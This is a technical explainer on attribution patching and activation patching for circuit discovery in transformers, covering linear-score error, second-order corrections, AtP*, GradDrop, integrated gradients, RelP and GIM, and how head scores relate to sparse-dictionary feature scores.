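# Linear attribution scores and activation patching for attention heads, dictionary features and error terms

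## Activation patching, linear scores and the kinds of node in a circuit graph

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what a neural network does in terms of its internal computations. For a language model, the explanation is often a circuit, a graph whose nodes are parts of the model and whose edges show which parts act on which others. The graph leaves out whatever matters little for the behaviour being studied. A full model has far too many parts to draw, so the circuit depends heavily on how researchers score the parts and what cutoff they choose. Activation patching scores a part by changing it and rerunning the model. Attribution patching estimates the same score from a gradient, which takes much less computation but is less accurate. Most large graphs rely on attribution patching or a similar method.

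### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector for each token. Researchers call this vector the residual stream because each layer adds to it without overwriting it. A layer contains several attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), each of which computes an output from the current residual stream and adds it to the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into one number, called a logit, for every entry in its vocabulary. Entries with higher logits are more probable as the next token.

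An attention head moves information between tokens. At each token, it computes a query vector and compares it with the key vectors at that token and every earlier one. A softmax function turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and the head outputs the weighted average of the corresponding value vectors. The MLP consists of neurons and processes each token separately. In the simplest design, a neuron takes a weighted sum of the residual stream's entries, passes it through a nonlinear function, multiplies a fixed vector by the result and adds the product to the stream. GPT-2 Small is a 2019 OpenAI model that many circuit studies still use. It has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and 3,072 neurons, and its residual stream has 768 numbers per token.

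Heads and neurons are hard to interpret, since a single one often responds to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders offer a finer unit. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to rewrite an activation vector x as a sum over a large dictionary of directions, of which only a few are in use at any time:

x = Σ f_i d_i + b + ε

In this equation, d_i is the direction of dictionary feature i, and f_i is the feature's activation, which is zero for most features on most tokens. The constant vector b is a bias, and the error term ε is the part of x that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained such dictionaries on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M, a small open model. Each dictionary had 64 times as many features as x has entries. The training objective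 penalised the squared reconstruction error and the total size of the feature activations. The second penalty pushes most activations to zero. The error terms still accounted for 1 to 15% of the variance in x.

The equation holds exactly because ε is defined as the part of x that the features and the bias don't account for. A researcher can therefore replace x with the right-hand side without changing the model's output, and then intervene on any single f_i, or on ε, as if it were part of the original model.

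A transcoder is also a sparse dictionary, but it approximates an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. Its features replace the MLP's computation, whereas an autoencoder's features only represent a vector at one site. The transcoder's error term is the difference between the MLP's actual output and the approximation.

### Patching one node

The usual teaching example is indirect object identification (IOI), in which a sentence contains two names and repeats one of them. *Attribution Patching*, by Nanda, uses the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which GPT-2 Small completes with "Mary". A second prompt differs only in that Mary gives the bag, so the right completion is "John". Papers usually call the first prompt clean and the second corrupted. The metric M is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Nanda favours this difference because any part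 of the model that only detects that a name should come next raises both logits equally, so its effect cancels out.

To patch a node, a researcher first runs the model on the contrasting prompt and saves its activations. This is the source run. The researcher then runs the model on the clean prompt, the base run, and notes M. Finally the researcher repeats the base run with one change: at the chosen node, the saved value from the source run overwrites the activation a. Everything before the node stays as it was, and the model recomputes everything after it. If δ is the difference between the saved value and a, the isolated effect of the node is

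M(a + δ) − M(a)

GPT-2 Small has a logit difference of about 3 on the clean prompt. If patching a head reduces it to 1, that head's isolated effect is −2, so the head was supporting "Mary".

A node's isolated effect depends on the pair of prompts as well as on the node. Nanda patched the whole residual stream at each layer and token of the IOI prompts. In the early layers all of the effect was at the token for the second subject (the giver), and around layers 7 and 8 it moved to the final token. This traces the information that differs between the prompts, but it doesn't show how the model recognises that the sentence calls for a name, since both prompts call for one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists other ways to alter the same sentence. For instance, swapping the first two names changes the answer's position but not the answer itself, so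 patching then distinguishes parts that depend on the name from parts that depend on its position.

The direction of the patch matters too. Noising puts source activations from the corrupted prompt into a clean base run, and tests whether the node is necessary for the behaviour. Denoising does the reverse, and tests whether the node is sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy case to show that the two can give different results. If a late node works only when two earlier nodes both carry their clean values, noising either earlier node breaks the behaviour, but denoising either one alone restores nothing because the other is still corrupted. If one clean input is enough, noising either node alone does nothing, but noising both breaks the behaviour. The joint effect of several nodes, meaning the change in M when they are patched together, can therefore be large even when every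 isolated effect is zero. Redundant "backup" heads in real models behave somewhat like this.

Some experiments don't use a source run. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset. The same formula applies with a different δ.

### The linear score

Activation patching needs a separate forward pass for each node on each pair of prompts. This is manageable for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small, but the number of passes grows quickly when the nodes are smaller. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron nodes for a single 1,024-token prompt in DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B, because each neuron at each token is a separate node. A stable estimate also requires averaging over many prompt pairs, which multiplies the number of passes again.

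Attribution patching replaces the intervention with a first-order Taylor expansion. For a small enough shift, M(a + δ) is close to M(a) + ∇M·δ, where ∇M is the gradient of the metric with respect to the node's activation in the base run. The linear score of the node is therefore

∇M·δ

When a node's activation is a single number, its linear score is a slope times the change in that number. A head's output has many entries, so its score is the sum of these products over all entries.

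One backward pass gives the gradient of M with respect to every node in the model, because backpropagation applies the chain rule layer by layer from M down to the embeddings and computes the derivative with respect to each intermediate activation along the way. Ordinary training uses these derivatives to compute the weight gradients; attribution patching keeps them. One pass is enough because M is a single number and every isolated patch starts from the same base run, so all the gradients are evaluated at the same point. The source run provides the shifts. Scoring every head, neuron and feature therefore takes two forward passes and one backward pass, followed by multiplication and addition.

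Nanda calculated how much compute attribution patching saves on GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads, with a 100-token prompt. Patching each head at each token takes 120,000 forward passes. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so attribution patching takes the equivalent of about four forward passes, or 30,000 times less compute. He concedes that the comparison is somewhat unfair, since a sensible researcher would patch whole layers or whole heads first and split up only those that matter. The gap is still very wide in practice. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, report that scoring all 32,491 edges of a GPT-2 graph over 100 examples took 1.6 seconds on one GPU. Studies that need many circuits, such as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), use gradient-based scores for this reason.

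Nanda usually gets credit for the method. His write-up of the work, which he began at the AI company Anthropic, is undated, and later papers cite it as 2022 or 2023. Kramár and colleagues also point to papers from 2016 and 2017 that had suggested the same expansion. Nanda presented the score as a way of generating hypotheses. He considered it worse for an important node to score near zero than for an unimportant node to score high, because actually patching the top-scoring nodes will reveal which ones are unimportant, but nobody will go back to check the nodes that were missed. Kramár and colleagues use the score this way, sorting the nodes by its absolute value and then actually patching them in that order.

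### Notation that differs between papers

The abbreviation "AP" can mislead because its meaning differs between papers. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) uses it for activation patching and writes "AtP" for attribution patching. In several tables of the earlier paper by Zhang and Wang, "AP" means attribution patching, which approximates activation patching.

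Nanda, Kramár and colleagues, and Marks and colleagues all take the gradient in the base run, which is the run that receives the patched activations. They appear to disagree because Nanda patches clean activations into a corrupted run and takes the gradient on the corrupted prompt, while the others patch corrupted activations into a clean run and take it on the clean prompt. It is less clear which run Zhang and Wang use, since their introduction describes an expansion around the corrupted activation but their list of symbols calls the starting activation clean. The gradient generally differs between the two prompts, so exchanging base and source can change the size of a node's linear score as well as its sign.

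### Graphs, grain and pruning

The grain of a graph, meaning how much computation one node covers, is the researcher's choice. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, use whole heads and whole MLPs. An edge in their graph stands for the contribution that an earlier node's output makes to a later node's input, and its linear score is the shift in that contribution multiplied by the gradient at the point where the later node receives it. Marks and colleagues use dictionary features and error terms, each at a particular token. Nothing in the formula prevents a researcher from mixing grains, and someone who has dictionaries for the MLP layers but none for attention will probably want to. In GPT-2 Small such a graph would contain nodes of very different sizes:

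| Node | Activation at one token | Numbers in the shift δ |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head | output vector, before the matrix that maps it into the residual stream | 64 |
| MLP neuron | output of the nonlinear function | 1 |
| Dictionary feature | coefficient f_i, usually zero | 1 |
| Error term of an MLP dictionary | vector ε | 768 |

A feature that is zero in both runs has a shift of zero and so a score of zero, which rules out most of the dictionary before any pruning. To prune the rest, the researcher either keeps each node whose score exceeds a threshold in absolute value or keeps a fixed number of the highest scorers, as Syed and colleagues do with edges. A higher threshold gives a smaller graph that is easier to read but explains less of the model's behavior. Marks and colleagues used a threshold of 0.1 when they studied how Pythia-70M makes a verb agree with its subject across a relative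 clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like". They computed the scores with integrated gradients, a method related to the linear score that takes more compute because it averages the gradient at several points between the two activations. The threshold left 86 nodes, some of them features and some error terms. With every other node set to its average value, those 86 recovered 0.21 of the model's performance on the task, a fraction that researchers call faithfulness.

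How far a circuit graph can be trusted depends partly on where the linear score differs from the result of real patching. The score assumes that M keeps changing at its initial rate over the whole shift, but a transformer contains many nonlinear functions. Zhang and colleagues define the error of a node's score as its isolated effect minus its linear score, and they find that a few nodes can account for most of the total error. If any of those nodes are near the threshold, approximation error alone can add them to the graph or remove them from it.

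It is also unclear whether heads and features can share one threshold. In an invented example, a head scores 0.30, and the dictionary for a nearby MLP divides that layer's output into eight active features scoring 0.05 each and an error term scoring 0.12. A threshold of 0.1 keeps the head and the error term but deletes all eight features, although their scores add up to 0.40 and they are the only nodes in the example that a person might be able to interpret. Marks and colleagues met a version of this problem when they compared their graphs with graphs of neurons. They conceded that error terms are too high-dimensional and coarse for a fair comparison with single neurons, and also reported results with the error terms removed.

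## Why a linear score misses the effect of a real intervention

A linear score misestimates the effect of an intervention when the slope of the metric M changes over the shift. For one node, Taylor's theorem gives the size of the error.

### The error for one node

Let H be the Hessian of M at the node's base activation a, meaning the matrix of second derivatives of M with respect to the entries of a. For a shift δ,

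M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + Φ

The left-hand side is the isolated effect and ∇M·δ is the linear score, so the error is ½ δᵀHδ + Φ. The quadratic term measures how much the slope of M changes along the patch. Doubling the shift δ doubles the linear score but quadruples the quadratic term.

Φ contains everything of third order and above. To bound it, Zhang and Wang assume that the Hessian changes at a limited rate between a and a + δ. At a fraction t of the way along the shift, it may differ from H by at most L₃t‖δ‖, where ‖δ‖ is the length of the shift and L₃ is a constant. The integral form of Taylor's remainder then gives

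|Φ| ≤ L₃‖δ‖³ ∫₀¹ t(1 − t) dt = L₃‖δ‖³/6

The assumption suits softmax and the smooth activation functions in most current models, but a function with a kink, such as ReLU, can violate it. Zhang and Wang estimated L₃ from the Hessian at three points along each patch. The bound held for 82% of the head and prompt pairs they checked in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. It failed for the rest because three points can miss where the Hessian changes fastest, making the estimate of L₃ too low.

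To illustrate the terms, suppose a node's activation is a single number s, with M(s) = s − s²/4 and s = 0 in the base run. At s = 0, the slope of M is 1 and its second derivative is −½.

| Shift | Linear score | Isolated effect | Quadratic term | Linear score plus quadratic term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 |

The linear score is a third too high for the smaller shift and twice the true effect for the larger one. Adding the quadratic term removes all the error in both cases, but only because this M has no cubic or higher terms; in a real model, Φ would remain.

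To judge a score without patching the node, Zhang and Wang compare the quadratic term with the linear score. Their reliability score is

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|∇M·δ|)

If Φ is small, R is the size of the error as a fraction of the linear score. In the example, R is 0.25 for the shift of 1 and 0.5 for the shift of 2. A value near 1 means curvature could cancel the estimated effect or reverse its sign. R uses the linear score as its denominator because a researcher who knew the isolated effect, the more natural choice, wouldn't need a diagnostic. When the linear score is zero, Zhang and Wang treat R as infinite and recommend looking at the absolute error.

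In practice R is a fairly coarse filter. On Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang used it to look for heads and neurons whose linear scores were off by more than 50%. A cutoff of 0.3 caught 89% of them, but only 36% of the nodes it flagged had errors that large. They report that R discriminates much better once they leave out the quarter of nodes with the smallest shifts or the smallest effects, which are also the nodes that matter least to a graph.

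### Smaller pieces and their interactions

The expansion also implies that a linear score can have a smaller relative error when a shift is divided among more nodes. This derivation is not from the papers. Suppose a shift δ consists of n equal pieces pointing in the same direction, each belonging to its own node. Each piece is a shift of δ/n, so its linear score is 1/n of the score for the whole shift, and its quadratic error is 1/n² of the original error. The error as a fraction of the score therefore falls by a factor of about n. In the example, the shift of 2 has a relative error of 0.5, and each of two shifts of 1 has a relative error of 0.25.

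This is a reason to expect better linear scores for neurons and features than for heads or whole layers. Based on their experience, Kramár and colleagues similarly trust gradient-based scores more for small nodes and suggest ordinary patching for layers.

The derivation leaves out interactions between the pieces. Patching both shifts of 1 together changes M by 1.0, but their isolated effects of 0.75 each add up to 1.5. The difference of −0.5 is the cross term δ₁ᵀHδ₂, which appears only when both pieces move. Splitting the node makes each isolated estimate more accurate but doesn't improve the estimate of the joint effect, because the two linear scores still add up to 2. Real features are also neither equal nor aligned. When features partly oppose one another, a single feature's shift can be longer than the shift of the whole activation, which can make its relative error larger as well.

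### Adding the curvature back

The obvious correction is to add ½ δᵀHδ to the linear score, but writing out H is impractical. Even for a residual-stream vector of 768 numbers, H has almost 590,000 entries. Zhang and Wang instead use a Hessian-vector product. They compute the gradient g = ∇M in one backward pass and keep the record of that calculation. Holding δ fixed, they then compute the scalar g·δ and differentiate it with respect to a in a second backward pass. This gives the vector Hδ, and half its dot product with δ is the quadratic term.

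The remaining error is Φ, which can still be large when the shift is large. On Pythia-410M's IOI prompts, one correction overshot so badly that it increased the error. Zhang and Wang's multi-step version divides the shift into K equal steps. At each step it moves the activation to the next point on the line from a to a + δ, recomputes the gradient and Hessian-vector product there, and adds the linear and quadratic terms for a shift of δ/K. The cubic bound for one step is L₃‖δ‖³/(6K³), and there are K steps, so

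|remaining error| ≤ L₃‖δ‖³/(6K²)

Five steps thus reduce the bound by a factor of 25.

A separate Hessian-vector product for every node would take more compute than the patching it replaces, so the nodes must share the work to save any. An appendix to Zhang and Wang's paper describes a shared version that computes one product for all components and reads each node's correction from that node's entries. Node i's correction then includes a term δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ for every other node j that shifts. These cross terms describe interactions, and only the term with j = i belongs to node i's isolated effect.

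Zhang and Wang report correcting every edge of their GPT-2 graph in 5.8 seconds, which is far too short a time to compute separate products. To test pruned graphs, they used exact scores for isolated edges, which avoid the cross terms but presumably lose most of the speed.

Computing the reliability score R requires δᵀHδ, so anyone who has R already has the one-step correction. Flagging nodes first, as Zhang and Wang recommend, therefore mainly saves work if the flagged nodes then receive a treatment that takes more compute, such as several steps or real patching.

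### Saturated attention

Kramár and colleagues describe two situations in which an important node can receive a score near zero. The first occurs when a head gives almost all of its attention to one token. A small change in the query or key then hardly alters the attention weights that the softmax produces, so the gradient is close to zero. A patch may still change the query or key enough to move the head's attention to a different token.

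In a made-up example, an attention head chooses between two tokens. The first token's attention score is 6 higher, which gives it a weight of 0.998. A patch to the query reverses the difference to −6 and reduces the weight to 0.002, a change of −0.995. The slope of the weight in the base run is about 0.0025, so the linear estimate for a shift of −12 is only −0.030. The second-order correction improves this to −0.21, which is still far off because the curvature at the starting point is a poor guide to the steep middle of the curve. R is about 6 here, so the reliability score would flag the query, even though a single correction can't make its estimate accurate.

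Kramár and colleagues' improved method, AtP*, recalculates the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for what comes after it. For a query, the steps are:

1. Run the source prompt and save the query. Run the base prompt and save the keys and attention weights.
2. Combine the source query with the base keys, and apply softmax to get the weights that the patched head would have.
3. Subtract the base weights.
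4. Multiply each difference by the gradient of M with respect to that weight in the base run, and add the products.

In the two-token example, this replaces −0.030 with the true change of −0.995 before any approximation is made. Correcting the score for a key takes more steps because every later token's query attends to it. The procedure recomputes the attention weights for each of those queries with only that key replaced, then adds the resulting scores over all the queries. A naive implementation takes computation that grows with the cube of the prompt length. Replacing one key changes only one attention score per query and rescales the remaining weights by a common factor, so the same result can be calculated with less computation. Kramár and colleagues report that the corrections for all queries and keys together take less computation than two forward passes.

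The repair applies only where the node is a query or a key, so it doesn't directly help a graph whose nodes are whole head outputs, neurons or features. Those nodes can also affect M by changing the queries and keys of later heads, and the score still uses a linear approximation of the softmax in those heads.

### Cancelling paths

The second failure can occur even when the gradient is roughly right. A node may affect M directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, by changing what later layers do. If the two effects have opposite signs and similar sizes, a small error in estimating one can eliminate most of their estimated sum.

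Suppose a node in layer 3 has a direct effect of 1.00 and an effect of −0.90 through layer 7. Its isolated effect is the sum, 0.10. A linear score that overstates the indirect effect by 10% gives 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, which is a tenth of the isolated effect.

Kramár and colleagues interrupt the cancellation with a method called GradDrop. For each layer in turn, GradDrop sets the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream to zero and calculates linear scores for all the nodes. With L layers, this takes L backward passes from the same forward run, although reusing intermediate results can almost halve the work. GradDrop then adds the absolute values of a node's L scores and divides by L − 1 rather than L, because the score is always zero when the node's own layer is dropped.

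For the node in the example, dropping layer 3 gives 0, dropping layer 7 gives 1.00, and dropping any of the other ten gives 0.01. The GradDrop score is (1.00 + 10 × 0.01)/11 = 0.10. This matches the isolated effect only by coincidence, since the score would be 0.05 in a 24-layer model with the same two paths. GradDrop also discards the sign. The method makes the node harder to overlook, as Kramár and colleagues intend, but unlike a linear score, its score doesn't estimate the isolated effect.

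Kramár and colleagues support the cancellation account by comparing direct and total effects. Among neurons in Pythia-12B, the three worst omissions that GradDrop corrected had direct effects of 5.35, 12.2 and 0 times their total effects. The median ratio was 0.77 among nodes with a nonzero direct effect. The first two omissions fit the account well. The third has no direct effect to cancel, although two of its indirect paths might cancel each other. Kramár and colleagues also found that cancellation often depends on the particular prompt pair, so GradDrop helps less when scores are averaged over many pairs. They recommend GradDrop for single pairs. For larger sets, they suggest plain linear scores for neurons and only the query and key repair for attention.

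### Three paths for integrated gradients

For both the saturated head and the invented M(s), the gradient at one end of the shift is misleading. If s starts at 2 and we patch in s = 0, the linear score is zero because the slope of M at 2 is zero, but the isolated effect is −1. Integrated gradients instead uses the average slope over the shift. Between 0 and 2 that average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change in s gives the correct effect in either direction.

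The justification is the fundamental theorem of calculus. If x is a vector of activations that moves by δ,

M(x + δ) − M(x) = ∫₀¹ ∇M(x + tδ)·δ dt

Researchers approximate the integral with a sum over a few values of t. Versions of the method differ in how much of the model changes as t goes from 0 to 1, so the meaning of a node's score depends on the version, even if the sum matches the integral exactly.

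One path moves a single node from its base value to its source value, and the model recomputes everything downstream at each step. The integral along this path equals the isolated effect exactly, and Zhang and Wang use it as a benchmark. For the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, with ten steps per head, it takes 10,240 backward passes per prompt, which they estimate at about 25 GPU-days per task. Patching each head directly would give the exact isolated effects in 1,024 forward passes per prompt, so this path has little practical use for scoring heads.

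**Everything at one site.** If all the features and the error term of a dictionary move together, one set of passes gives an average gradient for each of them. Each node's score is its own shift multiplied by its own average gradient. The scores at the site add up to the effect of patching the whole site, but a single score is no longer an isolated effect. To second order, it is

∇ᵢM·δᵢ + ½ Σⱼ δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ

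where the sum runs over all nodes at the site, including i. Each interaction term is therefore divided equally between the two nodes involved. The shared Hessian-vector product gives the same expression when only the nodes at one site shift, so it too assigns each node a share of the joint effect.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) introduced EAP-IG, which blends the token embeddings of the two prompts. EAP stands for edge attribution patching, the linear score for edges that Syed and colleagues tested. EAP-IG runs the model forward and backward at each of m blends, with every activation computed from the blended input. The score for the edge from node u to node v is the change in u's output between the two prompts multiplied by the average gradient at v's input. Five blends were enough in the paper's experiments, and the number doesn't grow with the size of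 the graph.

EAP-IG can also use Kullback–Leibler divergence as the metric. This compares the patched model's whole output distribution with the original one, so it applies to tasks without two obvious competing answers. In an unpatched base run the two distributions are identical, so the gradient of the divergence is zero and ordinary linear scores would be zero for every node. EAP-IG avoids this problem by using gradients at the blended inputs, which are not zero.

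The drawback is that an internal node doesn't follow the straight line that the theorem requires. For example, if the node with M(s) = s − s²/4 moves from s = 0 to s = 2 during the first half of the blending and then stays there, the average slope is 0.5 in the first half and zero in the second. The node's score is therefore 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, although its isolated effect is 1. Later nodes also move with the blend, which can change the slope again.

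The three paths diverge for the pair of aligned unit shifts from the earlier derivation. Each shift has a linear score of 1 and an isolated effect of 0.75, and their joint effect is 1.

| What moves | Sets of S or m passes needed | Score of each unit shift | Quantity estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| One node | one for every node | 0.75 | isolated effect |
| All nodes at a site | one for every site | 0.5 | share of the site's joint effect |
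| Input embeddings | one for the whole graph | 0.5, if both shifts grow steadily with the blend | average sensitivity while the whole input changes |

Only the first path estimates the isolated effect. The three are easy to confuse because papers call them all integrated gradients. Hanna and colleagues classify the method of Marks and colleagues as interpolating node outputs and say that the compute it needs grows with the depth of the model. That matches one set of passes per site, whereas a separate path for every feature would need much more compute. Zhang and Wang explain the difference between moving one head and moving all of them, but they credit EAP-IG to Syed and colleagues, whose method uses a single gradient.

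### RelP and GIM

A different approach keeps the single backward pass and changes the rules for passing a gradient through particular operations. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, take their rules from layer-wise relevance propagation. This older technique divides a network's output among its inputs layer by layer, ideally without gaining or losing any of the total. The RelP score of a node is ρ·δ, where the propagation coefficient ρ replaces the gradient. In code, most of the rules amount to declaring part of an operation constant during the backward pass:

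- Layer normalization divides an activation by its standard deviation. RelP treats the divisor as a constant.
- The activation function GELU multiplies its input x by a factor Φ(x) between 0 and 1, where Φ here is the normal distribution function. RelP treats the factor as a constant.
- In an attention head, RelP treats the attention weights as constants.
- A gated MLP multiplies two quantities that both depend on the residual stream. RelP halves the gradient through the product.

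For linear layers, the simplest rule is the ordinary gradient.

The GELU rule replaces the slope at x with the slope of the line from the origin to the point (x, GELU(x)). This gives the exact change in the neuron's output when a patch sets x to zero, but it can be wrong for other patches. We can treat M(s) = s − s²/4 the same way by writing it as s(1 − s/4) and holding the factor in brackets constant. At s = 2 that factor is 0.5, so patching in s = 0 gives a score of −1, which is correct. Patching in s = 1 gives a score of −0.5, but the true effect is −0.25. The ordinary gradient is zero at s = 2, so it gives a score of zero for both patches.

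Freezing the attention weights is more serious, because no gradient can then reach M through a head's queries and keys. RelP therefore gives a zero score to any node whose only influence is on where later heads attend. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) object to earlier relevance methods for this reason in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*. Their method, gradient interaction modifications (GIM), freezes the layer-normalization divisor as RelP does but keeps a gradient through the softmax.

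GIM addresses a case that looks like saturation but isn't. Suppose that a head divides its attention equally between two tokens whose value vectors are the same. Removing either token's attention score moves all the weight to the other, so the head's output doesn't change. Removing both does change it. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair, and they show that it makes the gradient small. If wⱼ is the weight on token j, eⱼ is its attention score before softmax and gⱼ is the gradient of M with respect to wⱼ, then

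∂M/∂eⱼ = wⱼ Σₖ wₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

When all the tokens with substantial weights have similar values of g, the differences almost vanish. The gradient is then accurate for the isolated effect, which is also close to zero. This differs from the saturated head, where the gradient did not capture a large isolated effect. Edin and colleagues want a score that reflects the joint effect rather than the isolated one.

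To get one, GIM calculates the softmax gradient as if the attention scores had first been divided by a temperature of 2. This makes the weights more even, so tokens with different values of g contribute more to the sum. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) condenses the rule into

w(2) + constant[w − w(2)]

where w(2) contains the more even weights. The forward pass still produces the usual weights w, but only w(2) contributes to the gradient. Edin and colleagues arrived at this rule by experiment and chose the temperature from results on Gemma-2-2B. In the saturated two-token example, it would change the estimate from −0.030 to −0.27 on its own, a large improvement that still leaves most of the effect unaccounted for.

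GIM also halves gradients wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same activation, including queries with keys and attention weights with values. Edin and colleagues give an example in which X = 3, the query is 4X and the key is 5X. Their product is 180, so setting X to zero lowers it by 180. The gradient estimate is a drop of 360, because it counts X's full contribution once through the query and once through the key. Halving the gradient gives the correct drop of 180.

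However, the correction is specific to setting X to zero. If a patch only reduces X from 3 to 2.9, the product falls by 11.8. The ordinary gradient predicts 12, and the halved one predicts 6. Edin and colleagues also acknowledge that dividing by two is too crude when a node feeds mainly into the queries or mainly into the keys.

They also acknowledge that whether a score should reflect one change or several together depends on the causal question. GIM assumes that a patch always affects all the interacting attention scores, so it is unsurprising that it was usually less accurate than the plain linear score when Zhang and Wang compared both with isolated effects.

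### Do the earlier repairs use only local curvature?

Zhang and Wang claim that AtP* and GIM fail because they correct only for curvature at the patched component, while most of the error comes from the network after it. Their evidence concerns neurons. For a neuron with input z and activation function f, they found that the second derivative of M with respect to z was 2 to 66 times larger than f″(z) and almost uncorrelated with it. Using ½ f″(z)δ² as the correction produced errors above 750%.

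The comparison leaves out a factor. If M′ and M″ are the derivatives of M with respect to the neuron's output, the chain rule gives

d²M/dz² = M′f″(z) + M″f′(z)²

The local contribution to the curvature is M′f″(z), not f″(z). M′ varies in size and sign across neurons, so f″(z) could correlate poorly with the total curvature even if the rest of the network were linear. The very large errors from the local correction may also reflect the missing M′.

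Zhang and Wang's results for neuron inputs and outputs provide a better test. Patching a neuron's input is equivalent to patching its output, because the output depends only on the input. But only the input's linear score includes a linear approximation of the activation function. In Pythia-2.8B, the median error was about 35% for inputs and 6% for outputs, so most of the error for inputs seems to come from the neuron's own activation function. Kramár and colleagues use neuron outputs as their nodes for this reason. A head's output enters the residual stream linearly, and a dictionary feature's coefficient enters the reconstructed activation linearly, so the error for those nodes must arise downstream.

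AtP* computes the full change in the attention weights, including effects of every order, rather than estimating the curvature of softmax. It would be exact for a query if M depended linearly on those weights. This query and key repair is local in the sense that it still approximates all later operations as linear. GradDrop and GIM are not local in this sense, because GradDrop alters the gradient at every layer in turn and GIM applies its rules to every softmax, layer normalization and product between a node and the output.

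Zhang and Wang wrote their own implementation of AtP* because there was no official one to test. They describe it as linearising the softmax in the backward pass and suppressing the gradients of components "whose activation region changes under perturbation". The published method instead recomputes the softmax and drops whole layers one after another. If that description matches their code, they tested a different method from the published AtP*.

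## How the score of a head relates to the scores of its features

If a dictionary covers exactly one attention head, the head's linear score equals the sum of the linear scores of its features and its error term. This follows from the chain rule and holds however poor the dictionary is. The equality doesn't extend to isolated effects or justify using the same threshold for heads and features.

### Linear scores add

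Suppose a researcher trains a dictionary on the output z of a single head. In the base run and the source run alike, z = Σ f_i d_i + b + ε. Subtracting one run from the other removes the bias b, so the head's shift is

δ = Σ δf_i d_i + δε

where δf_i is the change in the activation of feature i and δε is the change in the error term. Let g be the gradient of M with respect to z in the base run. Taking the dot product of both sides with g gives

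g·δ = Σ δf_i (g·d_i) + g·δε

The left-hand side is the head's linear score. On the right, g·d_i is the derivative of M with respect to f_i, because a small increase in f_i moves z by that amount along d_i. Each term in the sum is therefore one feature's linear score, and the last term is the error term's score. Marks and colleagues state the two gradients, g·d_i for a feature and g for the error term. The comparison with heads is not from the papers, and neither are the other derivations and invented examples below, unless a paper is named.

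The proof doesn't assume a good dictionary. A bad dictionary has a large error term, but the total stays the same. The equality also holds when the signed scores are averaged over prompts, but taking absolute values before averaging breaks it.

In code, the equality depends on treating the error term as a separate node. The natural way to compute ε is to subtract the reconstruction from z, but then an increase in f_i raises the reconstruction and lowers ε by the same amount, so z doesn't change and the feature's gradient is zero. Marks and colleagues avoid this by holding ε constant when they differentiate with respect to the features. They also copy the gradient at the reconstructed activation back to the original activation, so that nodes further upstream receive the same gradient as they would without the dictionary.

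A feature's score doesn't depend on the units of its activation. Multiplying f_i by a positive number c and dividing d_i by c leaves the product f_i d_i unchanged. The shift becomes c δf_i and the derivative becomes (g·d_i)/c, so their product is unchanged too. This matters because the split between activation and direction is a convention, and ranking features by activation alone or by gradient alone would give results that depend on it. Most dictionaries fix the split by giving each d_i a length of one. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does the same for a replacement attention layer whose many small heads each output a single number. It rescales each output direction to length one and multiplies the corresponding value weights by the old length, which leaves the layer's predictions identical.

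The choice of dictionary affects the scores of individual features. If a larger dictionary replaces one feature scoring 0.12 with two that point in the same direction and each have half its activation, each scores 0.06. The head's score is unchanged, but both features now fall below a cutoff of 0.1 and are left out of the graph.

### Isolated effects do not

In the earlier example, M(s) = s − s²/4 and s = 0 in the base run. The two unit shifts can represent two features of a head whose output is the single number s.

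| Quantity | First feature | Second feature | Sum | Whole head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear score | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Isolated effect | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, both features moving | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Only the isolated effects fail to add up to the value for the whole head. In general, the isolated effect of the head is the joint effect of its features and error term, and to second order it equals

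Σ (isolated effects) + Σ δf_i δf_j d_iᵀHd_j

with the second sum running over each pair once. For the error term, δε takes the place of δf_i d_i.

Zhang and Wang note that such interaction terms appear in joint patches, and say that they affect metrics for whole circuits but not the ranking of individual components. This is true of a list that contains only heads or only features, but not of a list that contains both, because a head's isolated effect includes every interaction among its own features, while each feature's isolated effect includes none. These interactions can therefore change whether a head ranks above or below a feature, even if a researcher measures both effects by actual patching.

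Zhang and Wang also estimate that measuring all the interactions among n components takes about n² Hessian-vector products. For the features of one head, n products are enough, because the product of H with one feature's shift is a vector whose dot product with any other feature's shift gives the interaction of that pair. With 20 active features and an error term, 21 products would cover all 210 pairs.

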